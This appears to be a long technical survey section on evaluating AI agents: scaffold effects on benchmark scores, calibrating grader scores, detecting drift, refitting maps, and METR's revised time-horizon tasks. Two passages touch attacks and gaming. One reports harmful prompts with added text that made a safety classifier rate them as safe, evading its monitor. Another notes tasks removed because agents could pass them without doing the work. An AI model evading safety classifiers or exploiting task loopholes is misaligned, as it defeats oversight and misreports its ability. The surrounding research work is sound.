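Changing the scaffold is only one part of elicitation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) gives an older example in which the overall elicitation effort differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple scaffold, which provided two command shells and a file editor and allowed at most 50 messages. The best public scaffold known to use the same model had reached 62.2%.

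The second figure comes from a public leaderboard, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Pimpale and colleagues note that top scaffolds typically use more computing power and often include prompts designed for the benchmark. Choosing the best entry on a leaderboard also favours scaffolds that suit its tasks. The 29-point gap therefore shows how much a determined team could gain on this benchmark, but the gain may be smaller on tasks the team hasn't tuned for.

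### Why the effects on safety scores looked small

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, seems to contradict these results. The study collected 62,808 answers from six models and analysed 60,112 of them after exclusions. The questions came from four safety benchmarks, which test for social bias, false beliefs, inappropriate refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinion to please them). Averaged over models and benchmarks, the share of safe answers was:

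| Method | Safe answers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no scaffold | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent, with a critic that reviews the answer | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 |

The changes for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are within the two-point margin that the study had set in advance for practical equivalence. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each to a separate call of the model and combines the answers. Most questions were multiple choice, and splitting them usually left the parts without the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing.

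A separate experiment asked the same 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between the two formats on four of the five sets of questions. Part of this difference may come from the grading, because one format was graded with an answer key and the other by an AI judge.

Scaffolding made almost no difference when the format was held fixed. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without a scaffold. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 against 843. However, this scaffold showed the whole question to every model call, so the result doesn't show that ordinary map-reduce would be harmless if the format stayed the same.

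The studies are compatible because they used different tasks. A GAIA question usually requires the model to find information, so the scaffold affects what the model learns before answering. A model can answer most of the safety questions in a single call. In the safety study, ReAct called the model again only if it had used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with records. In the other three quarters, the model was effectively asked the question directly with a different prompt.

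The headline figures also measure different things, because the safety study averages over models, whereas the GAIA gaps compare the best and worst scaffold for a single model. Averaged over the five models, the two planning scaffolds' GAIA Level 2 scores are only three points apart (72% and 69%), even though Haiku scored 26 points higher with one and Gemini 11 points higher with the other.

The averages in the safety study hide similar differences. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average across models rose by only 0.4. The multi-agent scaffold, whose overall effect was under one point, cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose text contained the answer. An evaluator working with one model and one kind of task can't rely on these small average effects.

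### Predicting scores and predicting rankings

Predicted rankings may stay more accurate than predicted scores when the scaffold is new. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied whether a small subset of a benchmark's tasks can stand in for all of them. A regression fitted to past agents relates results on the subset to full scores, much as a calibration map does for individual runs. Ndzomga tested the regression on left-out agents, and then on all the agents that used a left-out scaffold.

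| What the test leaves out | Variation in full scores explained (R²) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.54 | 0.90 |

These results use the best way of choosing the subset for each benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic. With a whole scaffold left out, the subset still ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly. On a web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average score, but the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

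New scaffolds may not be the main reason for the worse predictions. Leaving out a random fifth of the agents reduced R² even more, without any deliberate change of scaffold, so small samples probably explain part of the drop. Six of the seven benchmarks in the scaffold test had only two scaffolds, so the regression was usually fitted to data from just one.

The stable ranking finding is that new agents' results on the subset of tasks put them in the right order, so new agents still have to attempt those tasks. Two models can change order when both move to a new scaffold. In Thangarajah and colleagues' comparison, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B ranked second of six models in OpenHands and last in OpenCode, behind both of the models without fine-tuning.

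### What published evaluations leave out

Evaluators who want to add published results to a calibration set need to know how the researchers tested the model. Gringras and Salahshoor checked how often papers provide this information. They searched 112,303 records and used a language model to identify 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields.

The researchers measured how far the tested models were behind the best model available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Most papers gave no test date, so the researchers generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

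They also examined what papers disclose, using the 4,766 papers whose full text they could obtain and read by machine. Each percentage is calculated from only the papers to which the item applies.

| Information | Papers that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All the settings that apply to the model | 1.18% |

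Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every applicable setting, although the share rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. A missing setting doesn't make a result wrong, but readers can't tell whether their own runs are exchangeable with those in the paper. In the GAIA results, for example, a reader who didn't know the scaffold couldn't tell whether Opus solves 56% or 84% of the Level 2 questions.

### From accuracy to calibration

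These experiments measured base rates, namely how often runs succeed or answers are safe. None tested a calibration map for individual runs, and a base rate can change in many ways that affect such a map differently.

Take again the grader that gives each run either a high or a low score, with the old rates in the first row below. A new scaffold then raises overall accuracy from 50% to 68%. Here are three ways this could happen, along with a case in which accuracy doesn't change at all:

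| Scaffold | Runs that score high | Success rate, high scores | Success rate, low scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% |
| New, old map still correct | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 68% |
| New, label shift | 61% | 0.89 | 0.35 | 68% |
| New, failures look more convincing | 90% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 68% |
| New, same accuracy but more high scores | 80% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 50% |

For the same rise in accuracy, the correct probability for a high score may stay at 0.80, rise to 0.89 or fall to 0.72. In the last row, accuracy is unchanged, but the old map overstates the chance of success for high-scoring runs by 25 percentage points.

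An evaluator can sometimes use accuracy to prove that a map is wrong. The average of a set of calibrated probabilities must equal the base rate, so a map whose highest output is 0.70 can't be calibrated for a population in which 84% of runs succeed. More generally, the evaluator can compare the average reported probability with the measured accuracy. In the label-shift row, the old map's average is 0.56, well below the measured accuracy of 0.68. But a match wouldn't prove the map right, since errors at high and low scores can cancel.

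Gringras comes closest to showing that a scaffold can change what a score means. Grading refusals with a keyword-based classifier instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings about scaffolds. One reason is that such a classifier can misclassify an agent's long reasoning as partial compliance with a harmful request. Its errors then depend on the scaffold, so a map that corrects them for direct answers would be wrong for an agent's answers.

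A grader that reads whole transcripts could have a similar problem. In Starace's study, runs at Level 2 averaged 22 tool calls with ReAct, about nine with Planner-Actor-Rater and six with planner-then-executor. If a grader tends to give higher scores to long, thorough-looking transcripts, its scores would fall with the planning scaffolds even where accuracy rose. In the safety study, Gringras removed traces of the scaffold from the answers before passing them to the AI judge. This limits how much a scaffold's style can affect the judge's scores, but the agent may still make different kinds of mistakes with a different scaffold, some harder to detect.

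## Tests of drift detection and recalibration

A calibration map fitted last year still converts a top-bin score to a probability of 0.70, even if this year's runs are different. An evaluator can check whether the map is still valid by labelling some new runs and comparing the labels with the map's probabilities, or by watching the scores for signs of change without labelling anything. If the map is no longer valid, the evaluator must decide which labels to use to fit a new one.

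### Betting against the map

Vovk, Petej and Gammerman (2021), in *Protected probabilistic classification*, test probabilities by gambling against them. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before learning each new label, the gambler names a rival probability $q$ to the map's probability $p$. A positive label multiplies the capital by $q/p$, and a negative one multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. If the map is right, the expected multiplier is

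$$p \times \frac{q}{p} + (1-p) \times \frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1,$$

so no strategy makes money on average. Capital that starts at 1, never goes negative and has this property is called a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A gambler who turns 1 into 20 therefore has evidence against the map at the 5% level, however long the game lasted.

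Suppose a new model's top-bin runs succeed 50% of the time instead of 70%, and the gambler bets on 50%. Each success multiplies the capital by 0.71 and each failure by 1.67, so the capital typically grows by about 9% per label and reaches 20 after about 34 labels. If the success rate has fallen only to 60% and the gambler bets on that, reaching 20 takes about 130 labels. These counts include only top-bin labels, which would make up only a fifth of a random sample, so the evaluator would do better to label only high-scoring runs.

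A successful bet shows that the map is wrong, but not that anything has changed, because the 0.70 is an estimate from 200 runs. If the true rate was 0.65 all along, a gambler who bets on 0.65 will reach 20 after about 520 labels.

### Turning the bets into better probabilities

Since the gambler doesn't know the new rate in advance, Vovk and colleagues spread the capital over nine rivals. Each one transforms the map's log odds:

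$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad a \in \{-1, 0, 1\},\quad b \in \{0.5, 1, 2\}.$$

Changing $a$ multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so it is a coarse version of the prior-odds correction for a new base rate. Setting $b$ to 0.5 pulls all the probabilities towards one half, and setting it to 2 pushes them towards 0 and 1. After each label, the gambler spreads a small fraction of the capital evenly over the nine rivals again, so that it can switch when a different correction starts to work better. The gambler keeps half of the initial capital out of the bets, so the total can't fall below 0.5.

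The same bets give a protected prediction, which is the average of the original probability and the rivals' probabilities, weighted by the capital behind each. Its total log loss is lower than the map's by exactly the logarithm of the capital. In the worst case, it is higher by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, over a sequence of any length. Vovk and colleagues call this maximum increase the "price of protection". They also bound the extra loss compared with someone who knows in advance which rival to use and when. With one switch in 1,000 labels, the bound is about 12 in total, or 0.012 per label.

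Their main test used 45,211 sales calls by a Portuguese bank, in chronological order. They trained a random forest on the first 10,000 calls, of which 3.5% were successful, and tested it on the rest, of which 14.0% were successful. The capital grew to about $10^{3232}$, total log loss fell by 45%, and the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.90.

At any one moment, the protected probability is an increasing function of the original one, which leaves the ranking of calls unchanged. The whole rise in AUC must therefore come from comparing calls made at different times. The protected probabilities rose when sales became more common. Protection still gave good results when the researchers shuffled the features among the calls, which made the forest's predictions useless, so much of the benefit came from tracking the base rate.

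The method also received the true label after every call. When the researchers supplied only every 100th label, which still left about 350, the improvement was more modest. With labels this sparse, the gain in AUC on a similar dataset of electricity prices was only marginal. Evaluators who pay experts to inspect agent runs are usually closer to having sparse labels than to having one for every run.

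### Testing only for harmful change

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore changes that do no damage. The user picks a loss with a limited range, such as the error rate, and a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$. The test computes an upper confidence bound $U$ on the average loss in the old population, and updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the average loss in the new one as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when

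$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

If the running average of the true loss on new cases never exceeds the old loss by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$. The new cases must be independent, but their distribution can keep changing.

For the top bin, the loss could be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The old failure rate was 0.30 in 200 runs. With Hoeffding's inequality, $\delta = 0.1$ split equally between the two bounds, and a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm threshold is $0.30 + 0.087 + 0.05 \approx 0.44$. If the new failure rate is 0.50, the evaluator needs about 370 new labels to put even a one-time lower bound above that threshold. The bet against exactly 0.70 needed about 34. Most of the difference comes from allowing for error in the old estimate and for a harmless change, but Hoeffding's inequality also gives loose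 bounds here. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds built from bets raised alarms sooner.

Their experiments show why it helps to measure harm directly. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested whether various distortions raised its error rate by more than ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently did so, though it arguably looks the mildest to a human. They also tested a method that outputs sets of possible labels for photographs. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently reduced coverage by more than five points.

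The Brier score is bounded, but it rises when cases become harder to predict, even if the map is still calibrated. If more of the new runs get a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.90, a drift test that uses this score may raise an alarm although every probability is still correct. Testing the failure rate within a bin avoids this problem.

### Betting against exchangeability

A map can be wrong without having changed, and the two call for different responses. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents PITMonitor, which bets against exchangeability and so ignores errors that were there from the start. For each case, it records where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution. The value is 0.95, for example, if the outcome was higher than 95% of what the model expected. (For a yes-or-no label with probability $p$, the usual version draws a random number between 0 and $1-p$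 for a negative, and between $1-p$ and 1 for a positive.)

If nothing has changed, the newest value is equally likely to take any rank among all the values so far. PITMonitor bets on the ranks that have come up most often. Because the time of the change is unknown, it divides its capital among all possible starting times and raises an alarm when its total capital reaches $1/\alpha$.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in 96.2%, for all three kinds of change. These figures add up to 100%, so it apparently missed no change in any stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. The kinds of change differed greatly in how long detection took:

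| Change | Mean delay, PITMonitor | Mean delay, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, affecting all cases | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Gradual, affecting all cases | 189 cases | 27 cases |
| Local at first, then spreading | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

ADWIN is an older detector that watches for a change in the average of a signal, such as the prediction error. It was faster than PITMonitor in every test and raised fewer false alarms (0.9%), but unlike PITMonitor, it doesn't guarantee a limit on its false-alarm rate over an unlimited stream. PITMonitor's guarantee requires the values to be exchangeable until the change.

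Each of these cases needs a known outcome, so an evaluator who labels 20 runs a week would take almost two years to collect 1,919 labels. Detection is slow when a change at first affects only some kinds of task, as a switch to a new model might. It is also harder after a long stable period, and the evidence fades as cases from after the change join the comparison group. PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, so the evaluator has to check the recorded values to see whether it got better or worse.

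### Alarms from scores alone

Monitoring scores without labels is appealing because scores are available immediately and cost little. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this for four classifiers that score how harmful a prompt is. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams in which nothing changed.

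Each of 800 test runs began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched to 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counts 86.8% of them as valid detections. In the others, the monitor had already raised an alarm before the switch or raised one on a matching stream that had no switch. With the window of 100, valid detections took about 40 prompts on average.

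That is much faster than PITMonitor on gradual change, but the task was easier. The reference prompts were harmless and the new ones were mostly harmful, so the scores were expected to shift. Leong points out that the test measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. Variation among harmless prompts can also set off the alarm. When one classifier received harmless prompts from five sources instead of one, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

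A smaller test used 22 harmful prompts with added text that made one classifier rate them as safe. That classifier's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the prompts scored like ordinary safe ones. The small number of prompts probably also contributed, since a second classifier's monitor detected the change in only 14 of 40 runs, even though that classifier gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for the reference prompts.

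For the top bin, scores and labels reveal different changes. Here is what each kind of alarm would eventually do with enough data, leaving false alarms aside:

| Change in the new runs | Old map still right? | Alarm from scores | Bet against the map | Test for a higher failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More high scores, same success rate at each score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Same scores, top bin's success rate falls to 0.50 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
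| Same scores, top bin's success rate rises to 0.83 | No | No | Yes | No |

Scores alone can't reveal the last two changes, but a score-based alarm is still a good reason to start labelling. Which direction is harmful depends on how the probability is used. If a positive means that a model can carry out a dangerous task, a rise to 0.83 is the harmful change, and the evaluator should test for a higher success rate instead.

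Leong also tried to adapt to the new prompts by reweighting old labelled cases after an alarm, using a classifier trained to separate old texts from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, it separated the texts perfectly, and every old case got the same minimum weight. Equal weights amount to no reweighting, even though they give an ideal-looking effective sample size of 300 out of 300. Compressing the texts' numerical representations to 32 dimensions before reweighting raised coverage on jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for one safety classifier, against a target of 90%. However, the old cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so this wasn't pure covariate shift and the gain might not carry over to other changes.

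### How far back to look under slow drift

Once an evaluator decides to refit, more labels reduce noise, but older labels are more out of date. Suppose a bin's true rate moves steadily by $d$ per label, and the evaluator uses the latest $n$ labels in that bin. They are on average about $n/2$ labels old, so the average of their true rates is off by $dn/2$. Hoeffding's inequality still limits the noise, because it doesn't require the labels to have equal rates. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the total error is at most

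$$E(n) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}} + \frac{dn}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2d^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 0.0001$, a drift of one percentage point per 100 labels, the best window is about 530 labels. The noise is then at most 0.053 and the staleness at most 0.027, for a total of at most 0.08. Windows of 100 and 2,000 labels both raise this total to about 0.13. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the total doubles.

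These labels are all in one bin, so five equally filled bins need about 2,650 in total. Because $d$ is the drift per label, an evaluator who labels twice as many runs a month halves $d$, but this reduces the error by only about a fifth.

However, $d$ is unknown, and a drift this slow is hard to detect from the labels in its best window. The true rates in the older and newer halves of the 530 labels would differ by only 0.027, while the difference between the observed rates in two samples of 265 has a standard error of about 0.04.

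The evaluator can also give older labels less weight instead of dropping them. Barber and colleagues suggest giving a label $k$ places back a weight of $\rho^k$, with $\rho$ slightly below 1. The effective sample size is then $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ and the average age is $1/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.9962$ these are about 530 and 265, the same as for the best window, so under steady drift the two methods have the same trade-off between sample size and label age.

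Their theorem concerns prediction sets, and gives no margin for a bin rate. It limits the loss of coverage to

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of labelled case $i$ and $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the data as they are and the data with case $i$ and the new case swapped. If only the success rate drifts, by 0.0001 per label, $d_i$ is at most 0.0002 times the age of the case. The fading weights then limit the loss to about 5 percentage points, so sets with a 90% target still cover at least 85% of outcomes. With equal weights on the last 5,000 labels, the limit would be about 42 points.

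The evaluator has to fix these weights without looking at the data. This keeps coverage exact if the cases turn out to be exchangeable, which importance weights for covariate shift don't guarantee.

### Why a release calls for a fresh start

A new model can change the rate all at once. Suppose the rate jumps by $\Delta$ on the release date, and the evaluator has $m$ labels from the new model. If old labels bring the total to $N$, a fraction $1-m/N$ of them are out of date, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the error is at most

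$$\Delta\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right) + \frac{1.22}{\sqrt N}.$$

Written in terms of $x = 1/\sqrt N$, this is $\Delta - \Delta m x^2 + 1.22x$, an upside-down parabola. Its lowest value is always at one end of the range. The best choice is therefore either the new labels alone or as many old labels as possible, and never a window that reaches partway back past the release. With a jump of 0.20 and 50 new labels:

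| Old labels added | Staleness | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

For this jump of 0.20, once the bin has 38 new labels, using them alone works better than combining them with any number of old ones. With fewer new labels, the formula gives a better result when old ones are included, but only because it assumes the size of the jump is known. Before labelling the new model's runs, the evaluator can't put a limit on how large the jump might be.

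Fading weights adapt too slowly here. With $\rho = 0.9962$, labels from before the release still carry 83% of the weight after 50 new labels arrive, so the estimated rate would be off by 0.17.

### Stale maps and refitted maps

How much worse is a stale map than a new one in practice? Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured this for Laya, a small model that reads a text and gives a probability to each of several answers. They fitted a histogram map, which is a form of binning, on ordinary text and applied it to altered versions of the same questions. Putting everything in capitals did the most damage and cut accuracy from 68% to 50%. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over groups of questions, for Laya and for a model fine-tuned from it:

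| Questions in capitals | Laya | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.260 | 0.202 |
| Stale map, fitted on ordinary text | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Map refitted on text in capitals | 0.116 | 0.091 |

The stale map achieved 63% of the refitted map's improvement for Laya and 38% for the other model. A stale map can help if the new errors go in the same direction as the old ones. The experiment changed the inputs but not the model, and the stale map had been fitted on the same questions, so the results may overstate how much a stale map would help with new models and new tasks.

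Khan and Misri also compared 30 fine-tuned versions of the model. They corrected each version by fitting a temperature for each group of questions. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For questions with three to five options, the fitted temperature ranged from 1.03 to 2.08. On a question with two options, a temperature of 1.03 would turn 90% into 89%, while 2.08 would turn it into 74%. All 30 versions came from one training recipe and similar data, so releases that differ more could easily need more varied corrections. Khan and Misri advise refitting for each version.

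When labels from the new model are scarce, simple maps are more practical. Temperature scaling needed 10 labels per group to cut Laya's calibration error by more than a third, while a logistic curve needed 20, binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. From 40 labels on, the logistic curve did better than temperature scaling. With only 20 labels, the evaluator has to choose between a logistic curve, which has no guarantee, and binning, whose margin is too wide to use.

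The accuracy of a refitted map also depends on how closely the labelled cases used to fit it resemble the next cases. Refitting lowered the error for 31 of 33 versions when the test questions were a random part of the same pool, but for only 21 when they came from a set left out of the fitting. The labels came from a language model and the questions were synthetic, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

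### Choosing which cases to label

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding, with as few labels as possible, whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or kept it within a tolerance. Each prompt has an outcome of 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. An AI judge predicts the outcome of every prompt, and human labels correct those predictions.

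SOLD draws one prompt at a time, with a known probability for each. If $\mu$ is the average of the judge's predictions, $m(x)$ its prediction for the drawn prompt, $Y$ the true outcome and $r(x)$ how likely the draw was relative to uniform sampling, the estimate of the change in accuracy is

$$Z = \mu + \frac{Y - m(x)}{r(x)}.$$

Each estimate is correct on average even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge means more labels are needed. The method bets on these estimates and stops when its capital is large enough. The probability of a wrong decision is at most $\alpha$, whenever labelling stops.

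The usual advice is to label the prompts the judge is least certain about, because this minimises the variance of the estimate. But this can limit how much a bettor can safely stake. Suppose the judge is 99% sure on half of the prompts that only the new version is right, and on the other half gives each version a 40% chance of being the only one that is right. The variance rule labels a confident prompt about a sixth as often as an uncertain one. If a confident prediction is wrong, dividing by the small $r(x)$ can put $Z$ as low as about −6. The bettor's capital has to survive that result, so every bet must be small. Labelling each prompt with probability proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction would allow bets about six times as large.

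SOLD's design accounts for both considerations. In simulations and on two question-answering datasets, SOLD needed fewer labels than any other method tested. The variance rule needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

SOLD doesn't test whether a map is still valid, because accuracy can stay the same while the meaning of a high score changes. Its labels can help refit a map, but they aren't a random sample, so the evaluator has to weight each one by $1/r(x)$, which lowers the effective sample size.

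Researchers can also use a small set of new labels to learn where an old model fails. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train an "audit" model on some of the new labels to predict when the old model is right, and calibrate prediction sets on the rest. This guarantees coverage under any shift, because the calibration labels come from the new population.

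### Repeated checks and repeated refits

Each refit is another chance for a guarantee to fail. If an evaluator refits a calibration map every month on separate labels, and each map has a 10% chance that some bin's rate falls outside its margin, the chance that at least one of twelve maps fails is 72%. Repeated tests have the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated recomputing a lower bound with a 10% error rate as data arrived, and the chance of at least one false alarm quickly rose above 10%.

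One remedy is to divide the failure probability $\alpha$ among the refits. Giving refit number $i$ a share of $6\alpha/(\pi^2 i^2)$ works for any number of refits, because the shares add up to $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, five bins and 1,000 new labels each time, the binning margin grows from 0.108 for a single map to 0.16 for the tenth refit and 0.18 for the fiftieth. Halving the share at each refit is also valid, but it raises the margin for the fiftieth to 0.31. An evaluator needs this correction only to claim that no map in the series fails.

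Dividing the probability doesn't help if the evaluator checks after every label and refits when the results look bad. Failures are likely to be unusually common at that moment, so a bound for a sample size fixed in advance no longer applies. A time-uniform bound does, because it holds at all sample sizes at once, and a test martingale provides one. The evaluator bets against every possible rate $r$ and rules out those against which the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. With the capital spread evenly over all rival rates from 0 to 1, the rates that remain after $s$ positives in $n$ labels are those with

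$$\binom{n}{s} r^s (1-r)^{n-s} > \frac{\alpha}{n+1}.$$

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever ruling out the true rate to at most $\alpha$. For 140 positives in 200 labels, with $\alpha = 0.02$ for each of five bins, the range is 0.58 to 0.81. The binning theorem gives almost the same range, 0.59 to 0.81, but covers only one sample size. An exact binomial interval for one sample size would be narrower, at 0.62 to 0.77, so allowing for stopping at any time does widen the range.

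This bound assumes that the evaluator fixed the bin boundaries in advance and that the rate is constant. For a drifting rate, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different time-uniform bound, which covers the average rate so far but not the current one. After a new release, the evaluator has to start a new count with its own share of the failure probability, whether the refit was triggered by an alarm or by a schedule in a developer's policy.

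## Evaluators' records: revised task suites and re-evaluation schedules

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing at a time, but an evaluator who tests new models for years has to change the tasks, software and models together, and then decide what the old results still mean. METR's time-horizon programme, which began in March 2025, is a useful case because METR has published both its revisions and its analysis of them.

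### A logistic curve over task length

METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks each attempt. METR also times human experts on most of the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

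$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is a slope. The odds of success are therefore $(h/t)^\beta$, which is 1 when $t = h$. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so anyone who knows both horizons can work out the slope. METR's original figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, were 137 minutes and 25 minutes. That gives

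$$\beta = \frac{\log 4}{\log(137/25)} \approx 0.81.$$

With this slope, making a task ten times as long divides the odds of success by about 6.5.

The curve is a calibration map that uses task length in place of the grader's score. It is a parametric fit, like Platt scaling, and lacks both the binning and Venn guarantees. METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. The bootstrap accounts for the clustering of attempts within tasks, but it assumes that the curve has the right shape.

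Even a correct curve gives only the average success rate for tasks of a given length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A calibrated prediction of 0.50 would be far from GPT-5's actual success rate on most of these tasks.

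The straight line in log time is also wrong in places. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and replaced the line with a flexible curve. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On task families left out of the fitting, their curves predicted results with lower average error than a logistic baseline on all 12 measures. The gain came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the flexible and logistic curves nearly coincided.

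### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, so at most 102 of the old tasks stayed the same. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* explains that the removed and changed tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work.

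These edits affect old results in different ways. Correcting a scoring program can change the label of a past run. Changing a task's description creates a new task, so the old runs are not attempts at it. METR revised the human time for 26 of the changed tasks, which moves them along the curve, and for half of those it did not change the task definition.

METR gives both old and new horizons for seven models. For each model, the last column shows the new probability of success on a task whose length equals the old horizon, where the old probability was 0.50. This is calculated from the change in horizon, using GPT-5's slope of 0.81 for all seven models.

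| Model | Old horizon, minutes (95% interval) | New horizon, minutes | Change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 | −57% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 | −35% | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 | +7% | 0.51 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 | +29% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 | +18% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 | +55% | 0.59 |
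| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 | +11% | 0.52 |

GPT-5's horizon grew by more than half, but its chance of success on a 138-minute task rose by only nine points. With a shallower slope of 0.6, the rise would be less than seven points. The curves are so flat that a modest change in probability corresponds to a large change in horizon.

Six of the seven new estimates are inside the old intervals, and the one for the later GPT-4 version is just below its interval. This is limited reassurance because the intervals allow for an entirely new draw of tasks, while METR points out that the two suites overlap heavily. They share 155 tasks, so their estimates should agree much more closely than estimates from two independent suites.

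The revision also moved the horizon estimates for old and new models in opposite directions. A single prior-odds correction can't account for this, because it would raise or lower the odds for every model together. The revision also made progress look faster, cutting the horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though both calculations used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says this is natural when tasks are selected without a rigid rule. In the terms used earlier, the revision changed the shares of different kinds of task at a given length.

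A bigger change of tasks can have a much larger effect. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If the slope were still 0.81, a model would have a 2% to 5% chance of completing a computer-use task of the length at which it succeeds half the time on software.

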